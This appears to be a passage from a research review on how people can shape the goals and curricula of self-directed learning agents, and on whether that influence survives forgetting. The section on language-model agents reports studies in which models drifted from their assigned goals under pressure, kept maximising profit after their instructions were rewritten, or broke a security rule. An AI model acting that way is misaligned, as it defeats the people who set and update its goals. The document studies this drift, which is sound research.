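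The closest successor to HuGE is a method by Zakharov and Whiteson (2025), in *GoalLadder*. A person writes one instruction, such as "open the drawer", and Gemini 2.0 Flash compares images of states the robot has visited. States that beat the current favourite join a list of up to ten candidates. The model then compares pairs from the list, and each candidate $i$ has a rating $e_i$ that changes after every comparison, as a chess player's does after a game:

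$$e_i \leftarrow e_i + K\left(S_i - \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(e_j - e_i)/C}}\right).$$

In chess, $S_i$ is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and one half for a draw. $K$ and $C$ are constants. The fraction is the expected result, so a favourite with a 90% chance of winning gains $0.1K$ from a win but drops $0.9K$ after a loss. One mistaken comparison can therefore lower a good candidate's rating, but later comparisons tend to restore it.

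Every 5,000 steps, the top-rated image becomes the agent's target, and the agent earns more reward the closer it gets. On seven simulated tasks, with three runs each, the agent succeeded about 95% of the time on average, compared with about 45% for the best competing method that used a model's feedback. The five robot tasks took about 4,500 queries on average. An earlier method, which turns comparisons into a reward, needed about 15,000 to do equally well, even though its comparisons were always correct.

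HuGE uses rankings only to guide exploration, which protects its policy from ranking mistakes. GoalLadder also uses them to reward the agent, so mistakes can affect what the policy learns. Its ratings should average out random mistakes, but not consistent ones. If the model always mistook a gripper in front of a drawer for an open drawer, the agent would learn to hold its gripper there. With the same mistake, HuGE would explore from the wrong place but keep its original target.

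### A target from outside

In HuGE, the final target comes from outside, and the agent chooses only the intermediate goals. Under Sigaud and colleagues' definitions, the agent is therefore extrinsic, not autotelic. By contrast, the agent in *Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning* (Åström, Topp and Malec, 2025) chooses all its own goals and ranks none above the others. It learned to solve tasks in about the same training time as externally guided agents, but its performance was unstable.

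The ranking rule could probably be adapted for an autotelic agent by multiplying its usual goal sampler by the human score:

$$p(g) \propto p_{\text{agent}}(g)\, e^{-\alpha f(g)}.$$

People would then say which of two outcomes they preferred, without having a target in mind. At $\alpha = 2$, a goal whose score was lower by 1 would get 7.4 times as much practice as an otherwise equal goal. This would redirect the agent without adding anything to its repertoire, and it could favour goals that nobody had compared if they resembled ones that people liked. But a goal to which the agent's own sampler gave no weight would still get no practice unless some was reserved for it. None of these experiments tried this approach. They show that comparisons can guide an agent towards a fixed target, but not how far comparisons can change which goals an agent pursues when it has no fixed target.

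## Sharing the design of a curriculum between person and agent

HuGE's crowd workers could say which of two outcomes was closer to a target, but they couldn't change the target or ask the robot to learn something else first. In a mixed-initiative curriculum, both the person and the agent can choose what the agent practises next.

The term "mixed-initiative" comes from research on human-computer interaction, where it describes software in which either the user or the program can take the next step. For example, a calendar program might detect a date in an email and propose a meeting, which the user can accept, change or ignore. In a mixed-initiative curriculum, either the person or the learning agent can set the agent's next goal.

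*A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes planned assistance, which a helper gives in full at a set time, from interactive assistance, which can come at any time. Mixed initiative needs interactive assistance and an agent that can make its own proposals. The table lists four ways to divide the work.

| Arrangement | What the person needs to know | What the agent needs to provide | Where it fails |
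|---|---|---|---|
| The person orders the goals in advance | Which skills prepare for which | Nothing before training | The order doesn't change if the agent learns faster or slower than expected |
| The person adjusts difficulty during training | How the agent is doing now | Results that a person can read | A difficulty setting can't express a new kind of goal |
| The agent offers candidates and the person picks | Which outcomes are worth having | A short list of goals it could learn next | The person can't pick a goal that isn't on the list |
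| Person and agent alternate | When to step in | Signs of what it is doing, and a rule for conflicts | One side can crowd out the other |

An agent that follows a list written in advance has no initiative, but studies of such lists show how well ordinary people design curricula. The studies with real participants date from 2007 to 2022, and most used simple robots or small simulated worlds.

### Ordering the goals in advance

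In *Curriculum Design for Machine Learners in Sequential Decision Tasks*, Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues asked online workers to plan the training of a virtual dog. A program used rewards and punishments to teach the dog to obey typed commands in a simulated house with coloured rooms. The dog's final task was "move the bag to the yellow room". Participants couldn't use that command in training, but they could choose any number of simpler tasks, in any order, from 16 other houses. They then watched the dog train and had to revise their plan at least once.

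Peng and colleagues excluded 15 of the 95 participants for rushing or for twice submitting a plan with only one task. They tested the first and final plans of the other 80, a total of 160 plans with an average of 3.4 tasks. After training on these plans, the dog needed fewer rewards and punishments to learn the final task than it did without preparation. When the program training the dog made no mistakes, the dog needed less feedback overall, even counting the preparatory tasks.

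People's plans also prepared the dog better than 800 randomly generated plans did, but took more feedback overall. Plan length may partly explain both results, since the random plans averaged only 2.5 tasks and the longer random plans prepared the dog better than the shorter ones.

The participants were good at choosing relevant material. In 72.5% of their plans, more than half of the commands mentioned a bag or a yellow room, compared with 55.8% of the random plans. Plans with this feature worked better. The participants were less good at limiting how much feedback their plans used, though nobody had told them the amount. The main results pool first and final plans, so they don't show whether watching the dog helped people improve.

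Peng and colleagues then changed the dog's learning algorithm so that it expected the final task to involve whatever the person had taught most often, which reduced the feedback the dog needed. In effect, the change built in a rough guess about why the person had chosen those lessons.

Not everyone teaches from easy to hard. *How Do Humans Teach* (Khan, Mutlu and Zhu, 2011) observed people teaching a robot a simple threshold and found three distinct strategies, only one of which matched the usual idea of a curriculum. The survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) found very limited work on how people design curricula, so any general claim about what people do has to rest on a handful of studies.

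### Adjusting difficulty during training

A person who watches the agent's results can adjust the curriculum in response to them instead of predicting them. *Human Decision Makings on Curriculum Reinforcement Learning with Difficulty Adjustment* (Zeng, Duan et al., 2022) let people intervene at ten evenly spaced points in training. Each time, the person looked at the agent's progress and made the task easier, made it harder or left it alone. Ten choices among three options carry at most $10\log_2 3 \approx 16$ bits, about as much information as 16 yes-or-no answers.

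One task shows why human judgement might help. The agent had to get past a wall whose height the person controlled. It could jump a low wall, but to get over a high one it first had to fetch a box to climb on. An automatic schedule that raised the wall at fixed intervals kept the agent at an easy level for the first three million of five million steps. The agent became good at jumping and then failed to adapt when it needed the box.

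Zeng and colleagues report two human-guided runs on this task, both of which ended far ahead of the automatic schedule. One also clearly outperformed an agent trained on the full task from the start, while the other only caught up with it. In a second task, crossing a grid, guided agents coped with five obstacles, whereas agents trained from scratch failed with more than three.

That is encouraging for such a small amount of input, but the automatic schedule was a weak baseline because it ignored the agent's results. A sampler based on learning progress would have detected that practice on low walls was no longer helping. Zeng and colleagues also don't report how many people took part, and they acknowledge that the sample was limited.

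The results can also be hard to interpret. If success has been stuck at 40% for an hour, the task may be too hard, or the agent may be about to discover the box. The person has to guess which, and the difficulty control gives them no way to suggest the box.

### Picking from the agent's candidates

The agent could list a few goals on which it expects to make progress, and the person could pick the one they most want. This division makes sense because the agent has a record of its own successes and failures, while the person knows which skills would be useful.

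None of the human-participant studies described here tested this arrangement. HuGE comes fairly close, but its target is fixed. In SGIM-ACTS, the agent decides when and whom to ask, and the simulated teacher can only answer.

A list based on recent progress would have left out Pappalardo and colleagues' furnace goal, even if the person wanted it, because the agent first had to practise other goals. So the person needs a way to add a goal to the list, and it would help if the agent could explain what it has to learn first.

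### Taking turns with a robot

The earliest of these systems also comes closest to real turn-taking. In *Robot Learning via Socially Guided Exploration*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2007) built it for Leonardo, a robot that had an expressive face and played with toy boxes. Leonardo set its own goals and judged whether it had reached them.

Two scores between 0 and 1 influenced what the robot did next. Novelty rose after unfamiliar events. Mastery was the robot's average success rate on the tasks it could start from its current situation. The scores worked as follows:

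- When novelty rose sharply, the robot could turn the latest change in the world into a new goal.
- When mastery was low, it could practise a goal it already had.
- When novelty was low or mastery was high, it could explore by trying out actions.

A person could shift this balance. Suggesting an action, such as pressing a button, made exploration more likely. Pointing out an event, as in "Look Leo, it's open", made Leonardo more likely to adopt that event as a goal. But the robot treated these remarks as suggestions and might go on practising something else.

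The robot also showed the person what it was doing. It looked surprised when it created a goal and looked focused when it practised one. It glanced at the person after following a suggestion and made a confused gesture when it hadn't understood. Without such signals, a teacher can't tell whether the robot has declined a suggestion or missed it.

Thomaz and Breazeal (2008) studied how the robot Leonardo learned with and without human teachers in *Experiments in socially guided exploration*. In *Social Learning Mechanisms for Robots*, Thomaz and Cakmak (2009) give figures for nine people who taught Leonardo about a puzzle box. They had to make sure the robot learned to make a light turn blue, open the lid and play a song. The statistics imply that Leonardo learned alone in 12 sessions.

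| Average per session | Alone | Guided |
|---|---|---|
| Actions before first reaching any of the three goals | 11.2 | 3.6 |
| Tasks learned in total | 10.4 | 7.6 |
| Tasks related to the blue light | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Tasks related to the open lid | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Test situations, out of five, from which it could open the lid | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Actions needed to turn the light blue in the test | 2.7 | 1.7 |

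People mainly redirected the robot's learning. With a teacher, it learned over a quarter fewer tasks in total, but about 41% of them related to the light and the lid, compared with at most 18% when it learned alone. In *Learning from human teachers with Socially Guided Exploration*, Breazeal and Thomaz likewise describe the guided set of tasks as more focused and efficient, and the self-taught set as broader.

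Guidance also somewhat extended what the robots could do. Guided robots could open the lid from more starting situations, though they still failed from most. The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because these six differences are the significant ones out of 12 that the researchers tested, and the difference in lid-related tasks is significant only in a one-sided test.

### What people notice and what they miss

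None of the nine teachers concentrated on the song, the hardest of the three goals. They may have run out of time or patience. As a result, the robot got the least help with the goal for which it probably needed the most.

A second experiment by Thomaz and Cakmak shows more clearly what people overlook. A small robot called Junior learned what happened when it poked or grasped five objects. In one version, the experimenters moved each object through a grid of positions, which produced 756 interactions. In the other, 14 people chose which object to put in front of the robot and where.

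People were better at finding rare effects. For example, one box opened only when it faced a particular way and stood in certain places. People made many small adjustments around the positions that worked and spent little time elsewhere, so the robot got plenty of useful examples.

However, 29% of them never noticed that a poke could tip some objects over. Most also missed that Junior could grasp things very close to its body, because they put objects at a distance that looked comfortable. A single session with one person was often too short to teach the robot everything. In a related paper, *Learning about Objects with Human Teachers* (2009), Thomaz and Cakmak found that signals from Junior helped reduce people's mistakes.

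These results support taking turns. A person can lead the robot to a rare event that it would take a long time to find alone, and the robot can then try the dull or awkward variations that a person wouldn't think of. Junior didn't choose its own goals, though, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when the person and the robot disagree.

### Examples that reveal the goal

A person and an agent can share a curriculum only if the agent understands the person's goal. People often help the agent understand it without being asked. In each of two experiments in *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) told half of 60 online workers to do a task and the other half to show it to a partner.

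In the first experiment, the task was to reach one of three places on a grid. People demonstrating the task more often took a route that ruled out the other two places, on average in 1.8 of three trials, compared with 1.1 for those just doing it. In the second, some coloured tiles were safe and others deducted points. Demonstrators made detours over the safe colours and sometimes went back and forth between them. A standard algorithm for inferring rewards from behaviour learned more from these demonstrations than from efficient ones.

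An agent that simply mimicked the movements would copy the detours too. To benefit fully, it has to ask which goal would make this demonstration a sensible choice. With $d$ for a demonstration and $g$ for a goal, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(g \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(d \mid g')\,P(g')}.$$

*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) uses three blocks to show how a demonstration can be ambiguous. The red and green blocks are together, and the blue block is further away. The teacher wants blue next to green, but if the teacher pushes blue over to the other two, the learner can't tell whether the goal was to put it next to green or next to red.

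Suppose the learner considers both goals equally likely and expects an ordinary teacher to choose among three moves with the following made-up probabilities.

| Demonstration | If the goal is blue next to green | If the goal is blue next to red | Belief in blue next to green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move blue to the pair | 0.80 | 0.80 | 50% |
| Move green to blue | 0.18 | 0.02 | 90% |
| Move red to blue | 0.02 | 0.18 | 10% |

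In the second row, the belief is $0.18/(0.18+0.02) = 0.9$. An ordinary teacher usually moves blue, which tells the learner nothing about which of the two goals is right. A pedagogical teacher chooses demonstrations for what the learner will conclude from them. In the model of Ho and colleagues,

$$P_{\text{show}}(d \mid g) = \frac{P(g \mid d)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{d'} P(g \mid d')^{\alpha}},$$

where a higher $\alpha$ means a stronger preference for clear examples. With $\alpha = 2$, the teacher moves green with probability $0.81/(0.25+0.81+0.01) \approx 0.76$, up from 0.18.

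If the goal had been "blue next to red", a teacher who chooses in this way would have moved green less than 1% of the time. A learner who knows how the teacher chooses can therefore raise its belief in "blue next to green" from 90% to about 99%.

### Training both sides to be clear

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues used a simpler mechanism with two artificial agents based on GANGSTR and the 35 arrangements of three blocks. While practising, the pedagogical teacher tried to infer the goal from its own successful movements. It earned extra reward when the inference was right, so it learned to choose movements that made the goal easier to infer. In 500 ambiguous situations, its demonstrations were ambiguous 9% of the time, compared with 64% for a naive teacher.

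The learner guessed the goal of each demonstration, and the teacher told it whether the guess was right. A "pragmatic" learner, unlike a "literal" one, earned extra reward for recognising the goals behind its own movements. The next table gives results with 100 demonstrations per goal.

| Teacher | Learner | Correct guesses about the goal | Success at reaching goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Literal | 31% | 50% |
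| Naive | Pragmatic | 61% | 85% |
| Pedagogical | Literal | 50% | 63% |
| Pedagogical | Pragmatic | 69% | 89% |

Improving the learner helped more than improving the teacher. This is encouraging for efforts to have ordinary people teach robots, because engineers can change the learner but have little control over the person. With 1,000 demonstrations per goal, the gap in success rate between the best and worst pairs shrank to four percentage points (97% versus 93%).

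Even the smaller number adds up to 3,500 demonstrations, which would take a person 58 hours at a minute each. With fewer demonstrations, no pair mastered all the goals. The teacher was also a program that controlled the same kind of arm as the learner, and neither agent had a model of the other. A person's movements would look different, and a learner that is good at interpreting its own behaviour may be much worse at interpreting a human's.

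Instructions in words can also be ambiguous, as when "the red one" could refer to two objects. *Overcoming Referential Ambiguity in language-guided goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) applied the same two ideas to instructions for stacking blocks, and the learner again needed less experience.

### The teachability checklist

Drawing on research into how adults teach children, Sigaud and colleagues listed 19 features that a teachable autotelic agent and its tutor should have. They then checked three agents for these features. Not counting features they rated as preliminary, GANGSTR with its partner had 11, IMAGINE had five and DECSTR had four. The table shows the features that matter most for two-way teaching.

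| Feature | IMAGINE | DECSTR | GANGSTR with its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is proficient in language | Preliminary | Preliminary | No |
| It takes over the tutor's goals and practises them alone | No | No | Yes |
| It works out why the tutor gave an example | No | No | No |
| It tells the tutor what it has understood, or asks questions | No | No | No |
| The tutor keeps track of what the agent can do | No | No | Yes |
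| The tutor chooses demonstrations that reveal the goal | No | No | No |

Some of the ratings are debatable. Sigaud and colleagues credit GANGSTR with a model of its tutor, though the agent does little more than remember the tutor's proposals. Their text also contradicts their table on whether the tutor teaches by performing the task. The "no" in the table fits the experiments better, since the tutor never touched a block.

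They also point out that none of these agents could weigh a proposed goal against its own plans. When GANGSTR's partner proposes a goal, the agent pursues it immediately, whatever it was interested in before. If agents did weigh proposals, which would be more realistic, some would be more teachable than others, as children are. Human tutors spend much of their effort drawing the child away from other interests, keeping the child on the task and preventing frustration from ending the lesson.

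Leonardo had a basic version of this in 2007, because it could set a suggestion aside and it signalled when it had taken one up. Its successors had far better learning algorithms but lost much of its ability to communicate, probably in part because simulated partners can read an agent's progress directly from its memory, so designers didn't need to give the agent facial expressions such as surprise.

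Newer systems fill some of the gaps, usually one each. Agents built on language models, such as Eko (2026), can read and write ordinary sentences, so language is no longer the main obstacle. The readiness scores of Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) track what the agent can do. The robot in *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) can request demonstrations, which is a basic form of asking questions.

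Agents have been less reliable at adopting a tutor's goals. The agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* soon lost a user's request that it hadn't saved, while GANGSTR retained the goals its partner had proposed, even though it couldn't understand sentences.

### The missing long-run experiment

None of these studies lets a person and an autotelic agent both edit one curriculum over a long run. Leonardo had the right design, but the two sessions that Thomaz and Breazeal traced in 2007 cover only about 50 actions each. Zeng and colleagues' participants guided training for hours, but their agents had no goals of their own. In the simulated society of *AIvilization v0*, users and agents influence the same plans over many cycles, but the plans cover what the agents do in that society, not which skills they practise.

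A suitable experiment would let both the person and the agent add goals, remove them and change how often each one comes up. It would record who made each change and whether the other reversed it. That record would show whether the agent gradually displaces the person's goals, or whether people stop making changes once the agent seems to be doing well. Sessions of an hour or less are probably too short to reveal either.

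## Whether the influence lasts after the person stops

Sooner or later the person stops helping and the agent carries on alone. Suppose someone added the stack of three to a robot arm's goals, and the arm learned to build it. Four things could outlast that help, and the agent can lose each of them separately:

- The goal's place in the repertoire. A plain list keeps a goal indefinitely, but a list with a size limit may drop it, and a neural network that generates goals may stop producing it after training on newer outcomes. A language-model agent can lose a request that it never copied into its notes.
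- The goal's share of practice. Under uniform sampling this shrinks as the repertoire grows, and under learning-progress sampling it fades once the agent has mastered the goal. The goal stays on the list in both cases.
- The skill itself. The arm may still attempt the stack from time to time and fail, because training on other goals has changed its policy.
- Later goals reached through the added one, such as a stack of four that the arm first built on top of a stack of three. The agent can lose these in any of the same ways, but they no longer need the person's goal to stay on the list.

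Because of the last of these, a goal that opened a new region can matter long after the agent stops choosing it. Once the arm has built a stack of four, it can practise building a stack of five from there, since the stack of four is now part of its own experience. If the agent plans its way to a distant goal through sub-goals, as GANGSTR does, its route to a taller stack also passes through the stack of three. The arm then keeps practising the person's goal on the way to others, even if that goal's share of the goals it chooses is zero.

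This works only if the arm learns to build the taller stacks before it forgets how to build the stack of three. Otherwise it can no longer reach them. The influence is therefore less likely to last if the person stops just after the first lucky stack of four than if they stay until the arm can build it regularly.

### How practice on other goals erases a skill

An agent with one goal-conditioned policy uses the same network weights for every goal, so training on goal A also changes what the agent does when it pursues goal B. If $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the network's errors on the two goals and $\eta$ is the size of a training step, a small step on A changes the error on B by about

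$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_A \cdot \nabla L_B.$$

The gradients $\nabla L_A$ and $\nabla L_B$ point in the directions in weight space in which the errors on A and B grow fastest. Practice on A also improves performance on B when the gradients point in similar directions, but worsens it when they oppose each other. The damage continues until B reappears in the training data. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

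A replay buffer delays forgetting. It stores the agent's recent transitions (each a state, an action and the state that followed), and the agent trains on random samples of them. An agent that stopped practising the stack of three yesterday may still be training on yesterday's attempts.

The settings that Akakzia and colleagues used for GANGSTR show how long this can last. Each of 24 parallel workers has its own buffer of 1,000,000 transitions. In each cycle, a worker runs 10 episodes of 40 steps and so adds 400 transitions. New data replace the entire contents after

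$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{400} = 2{,}500 \text{ cycles}.$$

Suppose the person stops after cycle 500, when the buffer holds 200,000 transitions and a tenth of them come from attempts at the added goal. A training batch of 256 then contains about 26 transitions from those attempts. If the agent never attempts the goal again, the number falls to about five by cycle 2,500 because other transitions have filled the buffer. The buffer then starts overwriting its oldest transitions, and the last of the old attempts disappears at cycle 3,000.

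The calculation assumes that every episode runs its full length, that the buffer discards the oldest data first, that the agent samples the buffer uniformly, and that relabelling creates no extra stored copies. It also assumes that no later episode provides useful experience of the goal. An agent that keeps building the stack of three while pursuing another goal would keep adding such experience to the buffer.

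For GANGSTR, 2,500 cycles equal 600,000 episodes across all the workers. If the runs lasted about 240,000 episodes, as the figures in Akakzia's thesis imply, each buffer was 40% full at the end. In that case, the experiments were too short to show what happens once an agent's experience of a human goal is gone from its buffer.

### What happens when the stored experience runs out

A recent experiment ran long enough to show this, though its tasks were assigned. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars to park in four layouts, one after another, for 500,000 steps each. They compared three learning algorithms: SAC, which had a buffer of a million transitions; PPO, which discards its data after each round of training; and Drama, which trains a PPO agent inside a learned model of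 the environment.

When the second layout replaced the first, PPO and Drama quickly lost the ability to park in the first. SAC kept it until around step 1.25 million, 750,000 steps after its last practice. At that point its buffer held steps 250,000 to 1,250,000, so a quarter of the data still came from the first layout. The algorithms differ in other ways too, but the buffer is the most likely explanation because SAC began to lose the skill when the old data had become scarce.

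When Nolle and colleagues instead picked a layout at random for each episode, all three algorithms learned the four layouts about as well as they had learned each one separately. The networks therefore had enough capacity to learn all four layouts, but needed continued practice to retain them. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, helped much less, reducing PPO's average performance loss on earlier layouts from about 90 percentage points to 76 at best.

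An agent can lose a skill even when it keeps every transition. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained an agent on four small grid-world tasks in sequence with a buffer that never discarded anything. The agent learned a model of its world and trained its policy on episodes generated with that model. In each of three runs, it retained three tasks but failed the same one, with an average return of 0.25 to 0.51 against a pass mark of 0.6.

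Nijjer then examined the parts of the agent separately. Its world model still predicted the rewards of the forgotten task about as well as when that task was new, so the policy had stopped using information the agent still had. To fix this, Nijjer had the agent rehearse. After every 2,000 steps on a new task, it used its world model to simulate attempts at each earlier task, then trained its policy to imitate the best quarter of them. All three runs then kept all four skills, with about 15% more computation. Imitating stored successes from the real environment also worked in every run, but it preserved the vulnerable skill less well (0.68 on average, against 0.82 with simulated attempts).

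A system could presumably preserve a person's goals in the same way, without running more episodes on them. But the evidence comes from three runs per method in very simple worlds, and the experimenter set the order of the tasks. Together with the parking results, it suggests that a buffer can protect a skill for no longer than the buffer lasts, and that the skill can fail sooner.

### CURIOUS and the return to failing skills

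Agents that sample goals by learning progress have a built-in defence against forgetting. CURIOUS uses the absolute value of progress, so the agent practises a skill more when it is getting worse, just as it does when the skill is improving.

Colas and colleagues had the agent spend a tenth of its episodes testing itself on a randomly chosen kind of goal. Its competence at that kind is its success rate over the last 300 tests, and its progress is the difference between that rate and the rate over the 300 tests before. Suppose that picking and placing has dropped from 90% to 70%, stacking has risen from 30% to 50%, and the other two kinds haven't changed. With 40% of choices made at random, picking and placing gets

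$$\frac{0.4}{4} + 0.6 \times \frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.2} = 0.4$$

of the practice. If the formula counted a decline as zero progress, it would get only 0.1.

CURIOUS also uses the same shares to decide which stored experience to train on. If a kind of goal has a share of 0.4, 40% of each training batch comes from episodes in which the relevant object moved, whatever the agent was trying to do at the time. A failing skill therefore gets both more attempts and more training on old data.

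Colas and colleagues describe one run in which the agent's competence at picking and placing dropped around episode 80,000, apparently because it had been training on other things. The absolute value of its measured progress on that kind of goal rose, and so did the share of practice devoted to it.

They couldn't cause such forgetting on demand, so they tested the mechanism with a sensor fault. The agent learned to reach, to push either of two cubes, and to pick and place the first cube. After 237,500 episodes, the experimenters shifted the agent's perception of the second cube by 0.05 units, the largest error the success test allows. Success at pushing that cube collapsed, and average success over the four kinds of goal fell by about a quarter.

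CURIOUS recovered 95% of its earlier average in 43,000 episodes. An agent that had the same network but chose kinds of goal at random, for both practice and training, took 78,000. The difference was highly significant over ten runs of each, and the paper describes it as a 45% faster recovery. Since only one skill in four had failed, recovering 95% of the earlier average means that this skill was back to roughly 80% of its former level.

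The fault is an imperfect substitute for forgetting, because the agent had to learn a new relation between its observations and the cube's position rather than restore an old skill that other practice had eroded. The experiment does show that the agent detects a sudden failure and responds usefully.

The agent could miss slower or longer failures. With four kinds of goal, each gets a self-test in about 2.5% of episodes, so 300 tests take about 12,000 episodes. If a skill collapsed and didn't recover, both halves of the record would show failure after 24,000 episodes. Measured progress would return to zero, and the agent would treat the lost skill like one it had never been able to learn. A very gradual decline would produce little measured change at any time, so the agent might never practice the skill much.

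In quick tests, Colas and colleagues found that CURIOUS could handle at least ten achievable kinds of goal, but they expected it to fail with many more, partly because a single network tends to forget. *MAGELLAN* also uses the absolute value of learning progress to detect forgetting. Its predictions carry over between similar goals, so an agent that gets worse at growing carrots may also check whether it can still grow tomatoes.

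A stack the person asked for and one the agent found by accident get the same protection, because the formula includes competence and its recent change but not the goal's origin. The protection covers only the skill. Once the agent can build the stack again, progress returns to zero and the extra practice ends.

### Language-model agents that drift from an instruction

The nearest evidence on how long an instruction's influence lasts comes from agents that receive a goal and then work for a long time under pressure to do something else. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four language models manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions set one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The models then received news articles and emails in favour of a competing goal, such as profit, but no order to switch.

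The drift score compares the fraction of the budget that an agent invests in line with its assigned goal with and without the pressure:

$$\text{drift} = \phi_{\text{baseline}} - \phi_{\text{pressure}},$$

or zero if the pressure makes no difference or improves matters. An agent that invests 80% of its budget as instructed in a quiet run and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. When the prompt merely stated the goal, scores ran from 0.25 to 0.37 for minimising emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for maximising profit. Adding that this was the agent's one and only goal, and that it should ignore the other, reduced drift significantly for every model.

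The agents did worse in a second experiment, where they had to pursue profit for a while as a means to the emissions goal and then return to that goal. Three of the four models drifted substantially, and they drifted more the longer they had pursued profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 simulated quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right shares in all 240 runs, even after 64 quarters, and showed only slight drift in failing to sell the old ones.

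To find out why the agents drifted, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a meaningless message of the same length. Drift was mostly much lower, so distance from the instruction was not the main cause. When they kept the phase but replaced the agent's replies with random text, drift increased with the number of such replies. The agents seem to have continued whatever pattern their history contained, though most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

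Newer models resist the same pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model tested except GPT-4o mini. But when the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, many continued its mistakes. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across versions of the experiment.

Menon and colleagues also tested the opposite problem, in which a goal lasts longer than the person wants. After the agent had spent 15 steps maximising profit, they rewrote its instructions, changing the goal to lowering emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit, while the version of Claude that reasons before answering usually switched.

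How long the influence lasts also depends on what the instruction asks for. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and a rule to follow throughout. One rule favoured speed over security, and comments in the code argued against it. GPT-5 mini obeyed at first but broke the rule in every run by the ninth task. When the rule favoured security and the comments argued for speed, it showed no comparable drift. The other two models seldom broke either rule, though they drifted in some of the other value conflicts.

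In ordinary long jobs without such pressure, agents now seem fairly reliable at keeping their main goal. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) follows agents that build browser games over about a thousand model calls, while software repeatedly replaces the conversation with a summary, a process called compaction. On large projects, GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence to its original plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter of the work, but its adherence to the goal stayed at 100%. However, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that compaction drops instructions about how to work, or what not to do, six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A request to build a tower might therefore survive compaction while a request to practise towers more often than pyramids is lost.

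These agents differ from autotelic learners in ways that limit the comparison. They are supposed to pursue an assigned goal to the end, whereas an autotelic agent that masters an added goal and moves on is working as intended. Their weights also stay fixed during the run, so only the text they read changes. GANGSTR, by contrast, keeps a goal in a list that no summary can shorten, but it can lose the skill through training. The results apply most directly to agents such as Eko, which choose their own activities but carry their history forward as text.

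### The missing withdrawal test

A direct test would take the person away halfway through training and follow what the agent does next. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this with an autotelic agent. *Is this machine playing?* tests the later effects of self-chosen activity by setting new goals and editing the agent's notes, but its agents had not been given any human goals before the test.

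In Help Me Explore, the partner in the 20% condition stopped early, which comes close to an unplanned test of withdrawal. But it stopped because it had nothing left to propose, and the agent could still practice the proposed goals it had failed to reach. The falling number of requests in SGIM-ACTS doesn't show whether the influence lasts either, because that agent could still ask for help at any time.

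Research on people shows why the comparison group matters. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments in which people solved arithmetic and reading problems with an AI system and then lost access to it. After sessions of only 10 to 15 minutes, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had the help. Comparing them only with their own earlier, assisted work couldn't have shown that they ended up worse off than they would have been without help.

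Testing whether a person's influence on an autotelic agent lasts requires at least three groups. In one, a person adds goals during the first half of training and then stops. In another, the agent never has help. In the third, a program adds the same number of goals at the same times, but draws them at random from everything physically possible. If random goals have the same lasting effect, the variety of goals helped and the person's choice of them made no difference.

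Another useful experiment would be to copy the helped agent when the person stops helping, then let one copy keep working with the person while the other continues without them. Both copies would start with the same skills and memories, so any later differences would come from the withdrawal or from chance. Running several copies of each kind would average out the chance differences.

Three measurements would then cover the four kinds of persistence, as long as the experimenters also check that the goals are still in the repertoire:

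1. Practice share. If $s_{\text{helped}}(t)$ is the fraction of practice that goes to the partner's goals at time $t$, and $s_{\text{alone}}(t)$ is the fraction that the unhelped agent gives to the same goals, the lasting redirection is $s_{\text{helped}}(t) - s_{\text{alone}}(t)$. The time this takes to fall by half would be a convenient summary. Attempts at a goal as a step towards another need a separate count.
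2. Success. At regular intervals, the experimenters copy the agent, freeze the copy and test it on the partner's goals. Test episodes must stay out of the replay buffer, or testing becomes practice. *ContextEcho* (2026) uses a similar method on coding agents, taking snapshots of long sessions at several points and probing each one.
3. Descendant goals. For each new arrangement, the program records the one from which the agent first reached it. Tracing these links back shows which discoveries passed through an added goal.

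The third measurement exaggerates the partner's influence unless it excludes arrangements that agents also find without help. Suppose that 300 arrangements trace back to a proposed stack, and agents without help find 180 of the same arrangements by other routes. The proposal then accounts for at most 120 of the 300.

Two details of the set-up could decide the result in advance. An agent that must spend half its time rehearsing old proposals will show a large practice share even if its own sampler rarely selects them, so some runs should have rehearsal switched off. The second half of training must also be long enough to replace everything in the replay buffer. With GANGSTR's settings, that takes more than 2,500 cycles after the partner leaves. A buffer of 100,000 transitions would turn over in 250, so the test would need much less compute.

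How long the influence lasts should depend on the sampler. Under learning-progress sampling, the extra practice should fade soon after the agent masters the partner's goals, though the skills and their descendants could last. Under uniform sampling, the partner's goals should keep a small and shrinking share of practice. If the extra practice lasted much longer than expected under either sampler, the partner would have changed what the agent finds learnable, probably through the descendant goals.

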